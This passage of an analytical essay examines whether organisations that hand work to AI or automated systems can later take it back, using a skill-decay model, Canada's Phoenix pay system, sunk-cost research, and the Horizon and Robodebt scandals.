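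The exact threshold shouldn't be taken too seriously, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis. The simulated people began with a skill of about 0.8, and in this model a more skilled group could withstand a better AI. Park and colleagues also estimate $K$ from exam-style benchmarks, which put GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, at 0.96. But a model can pass a medical exam without being able to do a doctor's job.

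The paper's most alarming claim is that the loss would be almost irreversible, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The argument is that someone with no skill learns at a rate of only $a \times e$. With the paper's value of $e = 0.01$ and an assumed learning rate of $a = 0.1$ a week, that is 0.001 a week, so regaining full skill would take 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

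But learning speeds up as skill returns. If people stop delegating, so that $D = 0$, the first equation has an exact solution for someone who starts from zero:

$$t = \frac{1}{a(1 + e)} \ln\frac{H + e}{e(1 - H)}$$

To reach a skill of 0.79, the level left after 12 weeks of full delegation, takes

$$t = \frac{1}{0.101} \ln\frac{0.80}{0.01 \times 0.21} \approx 59 \text{ weeks}$$

This is about a seventeenth of the 1,000 weeks. A slower learning rate would lengthen both periods but leave their ratio the same. Someone who had delegated everything for just one year would start from 0.35 and get back to 0.79 in about 19 weeks.

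Park and colleagues give conflicting figures for how long skill takes to recover. Using $a = 0.05$, they write that recovery from zero to half of full skill would take about 2,000 units of time. The exact solution gives about 92, and elsewhere in the paper they report a recovery time of 77.8 for the same value of $e$.

In this model, the loss of skill lasts only if delegation stays high. That could easily happen, because a person who has lost the skill does worse than the AI and so has a strong reason to keep using it. If a manager tells staff to do the work themselves again but lets them consult the AI on difficult cases, they may never relearn how to handle those cases. Stopping all use of the AI would make the work slower at first but would restore the skill.

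The model may also be too optimistic because it leaves out the loss of teachers. Lowering $e$, the constant meant to cover education and training, has too little effect to represent that loss. Even a hundredfold reduction raises the recovery time only from 59 weeks to about 105, because skill in the model grows exponentially from even a tiny start. A real trade with hardly any teachers left could take much longer to rebuild. The model also treats skill as a single number, although the pilots kept their physical skills much better than their cognitive ones, and it ignores the harm people do while relearning.

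The calibration is weak too. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single figure for that field's decline, so the model was bound to fit. For colonoscopy, they assume that AI caused the whole decline, and their figure of a 65% loss in a year extrapolates from three months of data to a much longer period and to doctors who delegate everything. For aviation, they use a 38% decline over 20 years. That figure matches the share of Casner's pilots who missed the published heading (six of 16), but Park and colleagues treat it as the average loss of skill. They did not estimate the learning rate from any of the four cases, although it determines how long recovery takes.

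They also fitted the equation to maths scores from schools in 15 countries, using internet adoption in place of delegation. They acknowledge that this can't establish cause, since much else changed in those countries between 2003 and 2022. If the values they obtained ($a = 0.013$ and $b = 0.004$) are yearly rates, a decade of full delegation would remove only about 4% of people's skill. Relearning from zero would take centuries at those rates, but nobody would be starting from zero after that decade.

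### Practice without AI

Park and colleagues also found that an unreliable AI preserves human skill. In their simulations with $K = 0.90$, skill settled at 0.127 when the AI was always available, 0.16 when it was unavailable 5% of the time, and 0.346 when it was unavailable 25% of the time. The last figure is 2.7 times the first. Each outage forces people to do the work themselves, and the practice slows their loss of skill.

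This works only for failures that return the work to people. Insurance software that wrongly rejects claims gives nobody practice if it is left running, and neither does a fault that engineers fix within an hour. Few organisations would tolerate an AI that was unavailable a quarter of the time, and even then people would keep only about a third of their full skill. Planned drills give people the same practice at a time when it does less harm. The London Ambulance Service did this when it took its dispatch computer down on a quiet night in April 2017.

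The obvious remedy is to require people to practice without AI, and Park and colleagues simulated that as well. Baseline skill in these runs was 0.159, because they already included outages 5% of the time. When people had to do 20% of their work without AI, skill rose to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more skill, but they are wrong to say it preserves the majority of people's capability, because skill was still below 0.5. It passed 0.5 only when people did 40% of the work themselves.

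Practice could affect the timing in the insurer example. Suppose the insurer had moved its claims handlers to other jobs two years ago instead of letting them go, and had required them to keep settling a share of the claims. As before, the directors decide to revert on day 27, and the last supervisors who can teach the work retire on day 120. In the table, the rates are the same as above ($a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.02$ a week), and handlers are ready when their skill is back to 0.79.

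| Claims settled without AI | Skill after two years | Days to relearn | Handlers ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 222 | Day 249 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 111 | Day 138 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 66 | Day 93 |

With these rates, practising on 20% of claims halves the relearning time but people still miss the deadline, while practising on 30% lets them meet it with almost four weeks to spare. The rates are far too uncertain to use for setting a quota, but the table does suggest that a token amount of practice could do little good. In the long run, people have to do more than $b/(a + b)$ of the work, here a sixth, or they forget faster than they learn and their skill drifts towards zero.

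None of the studies of pilots or doctors tested a practice rule directly, and their evidence is mixed. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that the pilots' training may have covered only a few familiar failures. If so, practice would have to include surprises. For a claims handler, that would mean working on disputed and unusual claims, which a manager would be most tempted to leave to the AI. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

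Practice also costs money, and if the AI is better than the staff, some customers or patients get worse service while the staff practise. Simulators avoid the second problem, and Casner and colleagues think computer-based ones could maintain pilots' cognitive skills. Armed forces already accept such costs. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks they may never perform for real, and that developers have struggled for decades to find the cheapest way to maintain these skills.

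Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI off and track performance with and without AI separately. The second measure may be more valuable. Jacob Sherson, who studies how people and AI work together, predicts in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". Regular tests of people's unaided work could reveal it earlier. An insurer could give its handlers 50 old claims every quarter, hide the software's decisions, and have a supervisor mark the results. If scores fell, the directors could increase practice while they still had supervisors who could teach the work.

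## Whether the staff and the old system are still there

People who still know how to do a job can take it back only if there are enough of them and they have usable records and working tools. If there are too few, someone also has to train newcomers.

Staff are often cut first, because saving their wages is a common reason for automating. The old software may still work for a while, but it becomes useless once nobody maintains it or updates it for new rules. Its records start to go out of date on the first day after the switch, since new cases are entered only in the new system. An insurer might reinstall its old claims software in an afternoon and then spend months copying in the policies it has sold since the switch.

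The number of experienced people left to teach limits how fast an organisation can rebuild. Suppose hiring takes 30 of the 150 days the insurer needs to replace its claims handlers, and training takes the other 120. Six supervisors teaching ten people each would produce 60 handlers in that time. If three supervisors had already retired, the others could teach only 30 people at a time, so the insurer would need a second round of training and would have its 60 handlers after 270 days. With no supervisors left, it would have to find experienced handlers elsewhere or let beginners teach themselves from old files.

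### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2016 Canada's federal government switched about 290,000 employees to Phoenix, a new payroll system, after cutting many of the people who knew how to run payroll. Phoenix is conventional software, not AI, but its failure is unusually well documented.

Keeping the old system was also risky. It was 40 years old, and the department in charge had described it as close to collapse. According to Goss Gilroy's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, an independent study the government commissioned, it also depended on specialists who were leaving at a high rate.

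The government planned to save C$70 million a year, mostly by employing fewer pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. It cut about 1,200 adviser positions in 46 departments and agencies and created 460 at a new Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Many experienced advisers did not move there, and Goss Gilroy found no formal arrangements for passing on their knowledge before their positions were cut. Federal pay has more than 80,000 rules, and Goss Gilroy heard that a newcomer could take several years to fully grasp the work.

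The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) shows that the new staff could handle far fewer pay files than planned. Before the move, an adviser handled the pay files of 184 employees on average. Managers expected this to rise to 200 in Miramichi and to 400 once Phoenix was running. By July 2015 they knew that the Miramichi advisers could handle only about 150 each, which the auditors attributed largely to a lack of training and experience. At that rate, the 184,000 employees whose pay was moving to Miramichi would have needed about 1,230 advisers, roughly as many as the government was cutting.

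Phoenix would also do less of the work than planned. IBM, which the government had hired to help build it, estimated that it would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. To fit the budget, the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the automatic calculation of some kinds of pay. Advisers would therefore have to do more by hand, but the executives did not plan for more advisers.

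Time to return to the old pay system was already running out before Phoenix had paid anyone. Two weeks before the launch, the consulting company Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old system in parallel in case Phoenix failed. The executives did not consider this advice before going ahead. Officials had already told senior colleagues that they lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system running during a delay. The advisers' layoff notices took effect on 1 April 2016, and according to Goss Gilroy, postponing them would have required an exception to agreements with the unions.

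The contingency plan was little help. Officials finished it less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while they fixed the problem.

Phoenix went live in two waves, in February and April 2016, and employees soon found that their pay was late, wrong or missing. *Phoenix Pay Problems* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2017) counted the pay requests waiting at Miramichi, such as requests to record a promotion or correct an error.

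| Date | Outstanding requests | Employees waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2015 | 41,774 | 15,480 |
| 31 January 2016, just before the launch | 95,589 | 35,912 |
| 30 April 2016 | 206,223 | 72,182 |
| 30 June 2017 | 494,534 | 152,517 |

Outstanding requests had more than doubled in the year before Phoenix launched, while advisers were still using the old system. Part of that increase came from departments transferring their files to Miramichi, but the auditors found the advisers there were already complaining of excessive workloads. So moving the work to fewer, less experienced people probably caused delays by itself, and Phoenix then made them much worse.

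The department took four months to recognise that the problems were serious, and about another year to understand them better. By April 2017, about half of employees had an error in their pay. Entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so the department locked advisers out of parts of the system for about half of their working days.

Two agencies could still use systems of their own. Statistics Canada had kept its existing pay system for temporary census workers and used it instead of Phoenix. Correctional Service Canada, which has more than 7,000 officers working shifts, adapted its own scheduling system to send data to Phoenix. The government had no earlier system available for most other federal employees, so it had to repair Phoenix while continuing to pay them.

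### Why Canada needed more advisers than it had cut

By mid-2017 the government had hired, reassigned or planned to add close to 1,400 people to deal with the pay problems, in addition to the 550 advisers and support staff at Miramichi. Those 1,400 alone outnumbered the 1,200 positions it had eliminated. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Auditor General Michael Ferguson said that if the government had kept its advisers, they would have been there to help straight away. Instead it had to try to bring them back, "and in fact brought back even more".

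It needed more people because work piles up during a failure. Suppose the insurer switches off its claims software and takes 150 days to rebuild its department. With 400 new claims a day, 60,000 are waiting when the staff are ready. The time they need to clear a backlog $B$ is

$$t_{\text{clear}} = \frac{B}{c - a}$$

where $c$ is the number of claims they can settle in a day and $a$ is the number that arrive. If they can settle exactly 400, they never clear the backlog. If the insurer hires enough people to settle 440 a day, clearing it takes 1,500 days, or about four years. With enough people to settle 600 a day, it takes 300 days. An insurer that only replaces the handlers it let go has restored its old capacity, but its customers will still be waiting.

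Canada has had the same difficulty for a decade. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) reports that the Pay Centre received 94,000 transactions in the month to 25 March 2026 and processed 104,000, so about nine tenths of its work only kept up with new transactions. Staff processed 79,000 of the 104,000 manually. Canada never reverted to the old system, but it again came to rely on a lot of human work.

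A faster decision might have helped, but it probably would not have been enough. The health department of Queensland, Australia, had a similar payroll failure in 2010. Its managers set up a clear chain of responsibility and a full recovery plan within four months, whereas Canada had no comparable structure after 16 months. Even so, the recovery took more than 1,000 staff and contractors and cost over C$1.2 billion, and the department was still dealing with the consequences in 2017.

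### Phoenix in 2026

Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that runs Phoenix, has made progress. It reports that pay was 98.4% accurate at the end of 2025. In late March 2026, 206,000 transactions were waiting, 412,000 fewer than at the peak in January 2018. But 92,000 of them were more than a year old, and the department had aimed to have none that old by then. The number of these older cases had fallen by 6,000 in the previous four weeks. At that rate, clearing the rest would take until about mid-2027.

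The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026), which counts the backlog differently, found 233,653 overdue transactions in September 2025, affecting more than 133,000 people. In CityNews' *Public servant 'scared' to retire due to problems with Phoenix pay system* (2026), one public servant said she had received a demand for about C$10,500 because of an error in her file, in a case dating back to between 2014 and 2018. CityNews puts the total cost to taxpayers at about C$5 billion, roughly 70 years of the savings the government had hoped for.

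The government is now replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, another commercial pay system. It estimates the cost at more than C$4.2 billion, not counting what departments will spend on the move. The first three organisations are due to switch in the 2027–28 financial year. The Canadian Press' *Phoenix backlog needs to be cleared to avoid errors in new system* (2026) reports that all organisations should have switched by March 2031, 15 years after Phoenix went live.

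Existing errors could also carry over into Dayforce if staff don't clear the backlog before each department moves. In January 2026 the government shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two pay systems for so long, but this leaves staff less time to correct the records. The department is also dealing with the results of one automated system partly by adding another, an AI system that it hopes will help it process cases faster.

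The auditors found that officials were managing the new project well, and the Government of Canada seems to have learned from Phoenix. It plans to test Dayforce thoroughly and introduce it in stages, and it admits in its *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* that the original project "reduced capacity too early". PIPSC (2026), a union that represents many federal professionals, goes further and says that the expertise needed to fix Phoenix was gone when the system began to fail. The union has an interest in protecting public jobs, but the auditors' staffing figures largely support its criticism.

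Phoenix is a severe case. Few employers have 80,000 pay rules, and the government changed its software, its staff and the location of the work at almost the same time. A company that introduces an AI system gradually could find the faults while most of its staff are still there. But Phoenix is strong evidence that a failure can be obvious to hundreds of thousands of people, including the government's own officials, and still be slow to reverse.

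### Companies that brought people back

Some companies have restored human work much faster. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing an AI voice system to answer calls. The staff's union challenged the decision and said the number of calls was rising. In August the bank apologised and restored the roles.

This is close to an ideal case for taking control back. The bank reversed its decision within weeks, and it could offer the jobs to people who already knew its products and systems. It had little to rebuild, so reverting cost roughly the wages it had hoped to save. If it had waited two years, many of those 45 people would have found other work, and the bank would have had to train new people.

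Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer to reconsider. In 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. It kept the assistant, so people took back only some of the work. Klarna could recruit fairly easily because many people have worked in customer service, and a new agent can learn the job much faster than a Canadian pay adviser can learn theirs.

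Ford hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers over three years. It has not said that all of them had lost their jobs because of AI, so these moves may not all be reversals of AI-related cuts. The promotions were possible only because Ford had hired junior engineers years earlier and kept them.

These encouraging examples come from companies that wanted people back and could find them. A company that failed to find its former staff would have little reason to announce it. The changes were also recent, at least at the bank and at Klarna, so there were still plenty of people who had done the work before AI did. An employer that switches back from AI to people in 2035 may have far fewer to choose from.

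### Where trained staff come from

Layoffs do not immediately reduce the number of people who can do a job. A claims handler laid off by one insurer can work for another, or return to the first if its software fails. For a year or two, layoffs may make it easier to hire experienced people. Over time, though, some retire and others settle into different careers. If 10% of trained people leave an occupation each year and nobody replaces them, 59% remain after five years and 35% after ten.

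A hiring freeze weakens an employer's ability to take the work back, but the effect is hard to see at first because no experienced person loses a job. The people the employer would have hired never learn the work. If an employer stopped recruiting juniors in 2023, by 2028 it would have nobody with one to five years of experience, and the remaining staff would be closer to retirement. It couldn't fill the gap by rehiring, because the missing employees never worked there.

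IBM has used similar reasoning to justify hiring more beginners. In February 2026 it announced plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that AI was supposed to be able to do. The company argued that employers who stop recruiting juniors save money at first but later run short of mid-level staff. Hiring those staff from competitors costs more, it said, and the newcomers take time to learn how the company works.

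IBM's argument about running a business also applies to reversion. One company can hire from a competitor because the competitor has trained somebody, but if most companies in an industry have stopped training juniors, they can only compete for the same shrinking group of experienced staff. This matters most when they all need people at once, as they might if a fault appeared in an AI system that many of them used. A single insurer could probably find 60 experienced handlers after its software failed, but 50 insurers might not be able to find 3,000 in the same month.

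Fewer people may be getting this early experience. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. They attributed the gap to employers hiring fewer people, not to layoffs. If they are right, this is the slow kind of loss, which rehiring can't reverse.

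However, AI is only a possible cause of the missing jobs. Employers could also have recruited less because of high interest rates or to correct for rapid hiring during the pandemic, and the size of the gap depends on whether the earlier trend would have continued. The figure also covers white-collar work as a whole, so it doesn't show whether any particular occupation is running out of people who could replace an AI system. The cause makes little difference to an employer who later tries to revert, though, because someone who never became a trainee claims handler is unavailable whether the reason was AI or interest rates.

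An employer can protect itself by recruiting a few trainees each year and having them do real work alongside experienced staff. The insurer might need only five or six a year so that someone could still teach the job after its current supervisors retire. But it would pay for all of their training, and another company could then hire them away. Each employer therefore has a reason to train fewer people than the industry would need to take the work back.

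## Why organisations keep systems that are known to fail

An organisation can keep running a system it knows is faulty even when it still has people who could do the work. This is sometimes the right decision, because switching can cost more than the faults do. But managers may also keep a bad system because they paid a lot for it, or because dropping it would mean admitting the harm it has caused.

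### Sunk cost and switching cost

Suppose the insurer paid 100 for its claims software (all figures here are in millions of dollars). The software's mistakes will cost the insurer 8 a year for the next five years. Replacing it with human handlers would cost 20 once and then 3 a year. Over the five years,

$$\text{keep} = 5 \times 8 = 40 \qquad \text{replace} = 20 + 5 \times 3 = 35$$

so replacing the software is cheaper. The 100 is a sunk cost. The insurer has spent it whichever option it picks, so it can't be a reason for picking either. A director who says the company can't throw away a system that cost 100 million is making a mistake, though an easy one to make.

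The 20 is a switching cost, and the directors should count it because they can still avoid spending it. If enough experienced handlers have left, hiring and training raise that cost to 30 and the total cost of replacing the software to 45. Keeping the software is then cheaper, even though it fails as often as before. Canada's government raised its switching cost this way when it cut its pay advisers before launching Phoenix.

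The answer also depends on how far ahead the directors look. Replacement saves 5 a year, so it takes four years to pay back a cost of 20 and six years to pay back 30. A chief executive who expects to leave in three years has a selfish reason to keep the software in either case.

Who pays for the mistakes matters even more. If customers bear 6 of the 8 that mistakes cost each year, keeping the software costs the insurer only 10 over five years, compared with 35 for replacing it. The total harm is the same, but the insurer, which decides whether to replace the software, pays for only a quarter of it.

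### Experiments on escalation

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 students to play a finance executive. Half chose which of a company's two divisions would get $10 million for research. The others read that someone else had already chosen. Everyone then learned how the chosen division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. The table shows how much of the $20 million, on average, went to the division chosen the first time.

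| Result of the first choice | Student had made the choice | Someone else had made it |
|---|---|---|
| Division did badly | $13.1 million | $9.4 million |
| Division did well | $9.2 million | $8.4 million |

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for when people put more into a failing course of action, apparently to justify having chosen it. When students decided how much more money to give a struggling division, they gave almost 40% more if they had chosen to fund it earlier than if someone else had. Giving more can be reasonable, since a struggling division may need the money more, but both groups had read the same bad results, so need doesn't explain the difference.

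In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer studied how past spending affects decisions. They asked people to imagine running a company that was developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival brought out a similar plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 people, 41 said they would still spend the last 10% of the budget to finish their own. The researchers asked another 60 people whether to spend the same amount on such a plane when the company had not yet spent anything on it, and only 10 said yes.

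They also ran a field experiment with 60 people buying season tickets at a university theatre. Some paid the full $15, and others, chosen at random, got a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in both discount groups. The difference had mostly gone by the second half, which suggests that the effect of a sunk cost can fade.

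Later studies had mixed results. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychology experiments with more than 6,000 people, asked participants whether they would go to a football match in freezing weather. They were more willing to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free, but the difference was only about 0.3 standard deviations. In a field experiment in Zambia, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) found no evidence that households used a water treatment more if they had paid more for it.

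Research on escalation is also mixed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) found no sign of it in marketing decisions, but a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues (2012) found that people escalate more, on average, when they were responsible for the original decision. Both effects are probably real, but they depend on the situation and are often modest.

If Staw is right, someone who did not choose the system should decide whether to keep it. That is easy to arrange and would probably help the insurer. But the British Post Office changed its chief executive several times while defending its Horizon accounting system, so personal pride can't be the whole explanation there.

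### Horizon

In 2000 the Post Office installed Horizon, a system built by ICL, which Fujitsu later took over. Subpostmasters, who run the local branches, had to use it. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and if the branch held less, the subpostmaster had to pay the difference. Horizon gave them no way to dispute a figure, so they had to ring a helpline.

According to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), subpostmasters reported unexplained shortfalls from the start, and internal documents show that some Post Office staff suspected Horizon as early as November 2000. Fujitsu also received complaints about "phantom" sales. In April 2001 it recorded that Royal Mail engineers had seen phantom transactions at one branch, but still concluded that the operators had made mistakes.

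The Post Office could have checked disputed shortfalls against Fujitsu's record of every keystroke in every branch, which it had a contractual right to see. But obtaining the data cost money, and the contract limited how many requests the Post Office could make each year. It normally relied on less detailed management data and treated the shortfalls as debts.

The Post Office brought its own prosecutions. Josephine Hamilton, a subpostmistress, rang the Horizon helpdesk 26 times between October 2003 and June 2006. The Post Office's investigator found no evidence that she had stolen anything. She pleaded guilty to false accounting. The Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge only if she repaid £36,644, and it would not accept a plea that blamed the computer.

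In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly reported on the problems. Two Members of Parliament also raised constituents' complaints with a minister, who passed them on to the Post Office's managing director. In 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office accountant, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He considered an independent review, but warned that any perception that the Post Office "doubts its own systems" would halt every criminal prosecution and raise questions about people already in prison.

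Ismay also cited past prosecutions as support for Horizon, and in January 2012 the board heard that the Post Office had won every criminal case that relied on it. These wins were very weak evidence that Horizon worked, because defendants could not see Fujitsu's records of bugs and many pleaded guilty to get a lighter sentence.

Some staff knew about particular faults. In 2010 Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug affecting about 40 branches. Nobody had yet told the branches. A note for the meeting listed the risks of each possible fix, including that one fix might reveal that Horizon could lose data. In July 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu employee had known about bugs and failed to mention them when giving evidence for it. On Clarke's advice, staff began weekly calls to collect reports of defects. Within weeks, he heard that someone had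 ordered the minutes of a call to be destroyed.

The Post Office stopped bringing its own prosecutions in about 2015 but went on defending Horizon until a civil case by about 550 former subpostmasters forced it to change course. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court case *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* that 22 bugs had had a lasting effect on branch accounts. He described the Post Office's denials as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat", according to the Law Gazette.

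The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions from the Post Office Horizon scandal in April 2021. Around 1,000 people had been wrongfully prosecuted, and a public inquiry found a "real possibility" that the scandal had led to 13 suicides, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

The Post Office still uses a later version of Horizon. It tried to build a replacement itself but gave up in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. It agreed to pay Fujitsu up to £72 million for another year. In *Why is Fujitsu still winning government contracts after the Post Office scandal?*, Moore asked the Post Office why, and it answered that it could not turn Horizon off overnight and have a new system running the next day. Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu finally thrown out of Post Office in £500m Horizon replacement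 deals* reports that in May 2026 the Post Office chose new suppliers to run Horizon and replace it by 2030. The contract for the replacement software was still unsigned in mid-June, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026).

This is a switching cost, because branches need a working till every day, but it does not explain the earlier years. The Post Office could have kept Horizon but stopped treating its figures as proof of theft until someone had checked the keystroke data. Restricting the system in this way would have spared most of the victims.

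Sunk cost doesn't seem to explain much either. The Post Office has paid Fujitsu more than £2.5 billion, but in the internal documents that the Court of Appeal discusses in most detail, staff worry about prosecutions and reputation, not the money already spent.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was much easier to switch off than Horizon. It was an automated process for recovering welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one.

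Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Averaging that income over the year puts A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, even if they had reported everything correctly. The government demanded money back from people in this position unless they could prove they hadn't earned the income while on benefits.

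The Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, an article for lawyers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a manager at Human Services, the separate department developing the scheme, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal for ministers. The version that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

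Saving money seems to have been the main reason for continuing the Robodebt scheme. In the preface to the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

By the end of 2016 critics were publicly attacking the scheme as inaccurate and possibly unlawful. Human Services paused it in January 2017, as optimists would expect after a visible malfunction. The department used the pause to improve how people experienced the process, but it kept the averaging.

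The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, was examining Robodebt at the same time. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Royal Commission found that officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but falsely said that the scheme had since changed and the advice no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission itself found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigation should have ended the scheme, but in April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that it was lawful. This gave officials a reason to continue, and the scheme resumed.

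Tribunals also rejected income averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the government kept using the method on everyone else.

Litigation eventually stopped Robodebt. After a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government consulted the Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November the government announced it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. It later cancelled the debts and began issuing refunds. According to HR Career's *Judge brands Robodebt "shame"*, the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them.

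The government ended the practice about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice, and the 2017 pause shows that it could have stopped much earlier. Switching away from the system would have been easy, but by stopping, the government stood to lose the expected savings. The longer it continued, the more it would have to refund.

### Blame, liability and hidden evidence

In both cases officials treated a possible malfunction as misconduct by the person it had harmed. The Post Office assumed a subpostmaster with a shortfall was dishonest or at best careless. Australian officials assumed a person with a debt calculated by income averaging must have failed to report income. The Royal Commission, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, called this "an extraordinary assumption".

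This makes complaints much less useful as a warning. A manager who trusts the system can dismiss even a hundred complaints as excuses from guilty people. Lawyers for three of the subpostmasters pointed out that Horizon was more likely to be at fault, because the Post Office had selected people of good character, who were unlikely to have all turned to crime.

Liability gave managers a further reason not to look. Past harm differs from past spending because the organisation may have to pay for it only if the fault comes to light. Suppose the insurer owes its customers $L$ million for valid claims it has rejected. If it replaces the software, the fault becomes public and it has to pay. If it keeps the software, there is only a probability $p$ that the fault comes out anyway. Using the earlier costs of 35 and 40, replacement is cheaper for the insurer only if

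$$35 + L < 40 + pL, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > 1 - \frac{5}{L}$$

If an insurer owes 10 million for wrongly rejected claims, replacing the software saves it money only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. If it owes 50 million, the chance has to be above 90%. A selfish insurer therefore has less reason to admit the fault as the harm grows. This calculation leaves out the further claims it will wrongly reject if it keeps the software and any punishment for a cover-up, both of which are reasons to admit the fault early.

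Keeping a failing system can be very expensive in the long run. By the end of September 2026, the British government and the Post Office had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 Horizon claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The new contracts to run and replace Horizon come to about £490 million.

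Ismay's warning about stayed prosecutions is good evidence that liability influenced the Post Office. It's less clear what individual managers believed, and the Court of Appeal declined to say whether any of them privately doubted Horizon or honestly thought it was sound. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated over Robodebt. A faulty system can evidently survive when a few people hide the problem and many others accept what they're told.

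The people affected could not inspect the evidence that would have cleared them. Subpostmasters had no access to the bug records, and Fujitsu could alter a branch's accounts remotely so that the changes looked like the subpostmaster's own. Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to find proof of their earnings in particular fortnights years before. They also could not have known about the 2014 legal advice.

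Neither system was modern AI, which matters most for this kind of evidence. Anyone with a calculator could show why averaging was wrong, and experts could trace Horizon's bugs. An AI system that rejects insurance claims may follow no rule that an outsider could check. But if the supplier has kept the same version of the model, an expert could rerun a disputed claim and see whether changing an irrelevant detail changes the result. The customer would still need the insurer or a court to grant access.

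Blame and liability don't depend on the type of software, so they should apply to AI too. Blame may even be a bigger problem with a very accurate system. If an AI system wrongly accuses one customer in 10,000, almost everyone who deals with it will have good reason to trust it, and the accused customer's denial will be less believable.

### How long correction took

Courts, journalists and inquiries did eventually correct both failures, which counts in favour of the optimistic view. Courts overturned convictions, governments paid compensation, and investigators established much of what officials had hidden, but this took a long time.

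| | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| First known internal warning | 2000 | November 2014 |
| Prominent public criticism | 2009 | Late 2016 |
| Court ruling or policy change that settled the matter | December 2019 | November 2019 |
| Delay after the first warning | 19 years | 5 years |
| Delay after public criticism | 10 years | 3 years |

The inquiries began even later, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) in September 2020 and Australia's Royal Commission in August 2022. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes of the Horizon inquiry's report were months from publication. In Australia, evidence from the Royal Commission led to a second settlement for Robodebt's victims, the subject of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Such inquiries can explain a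 failure and improve compensation, but they start much too late to stop it.

Very little of the delay was spent noticing the problems, so almost all of it counts as $t_{\text{decide}}$ in the timing comparison. Subpostmasters saw the shortfalls as they happened, and government lawyers had spotted the flaw in Robodebt before it launched. The insurer's last supervisors retire on day 120, so even a three-year delay would be about nine times too long.

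Public attention sped up redress for the subpostmasters, but that attention came four years after a judgment of almost 200,000 words had established that Horizon was unreliable. Lloyd writes in *Post Office scandal* that their battle accelerated dramatically after the television drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* was broadcast in January 2024. This fits the idea that a warning has to be visceral to move the public.

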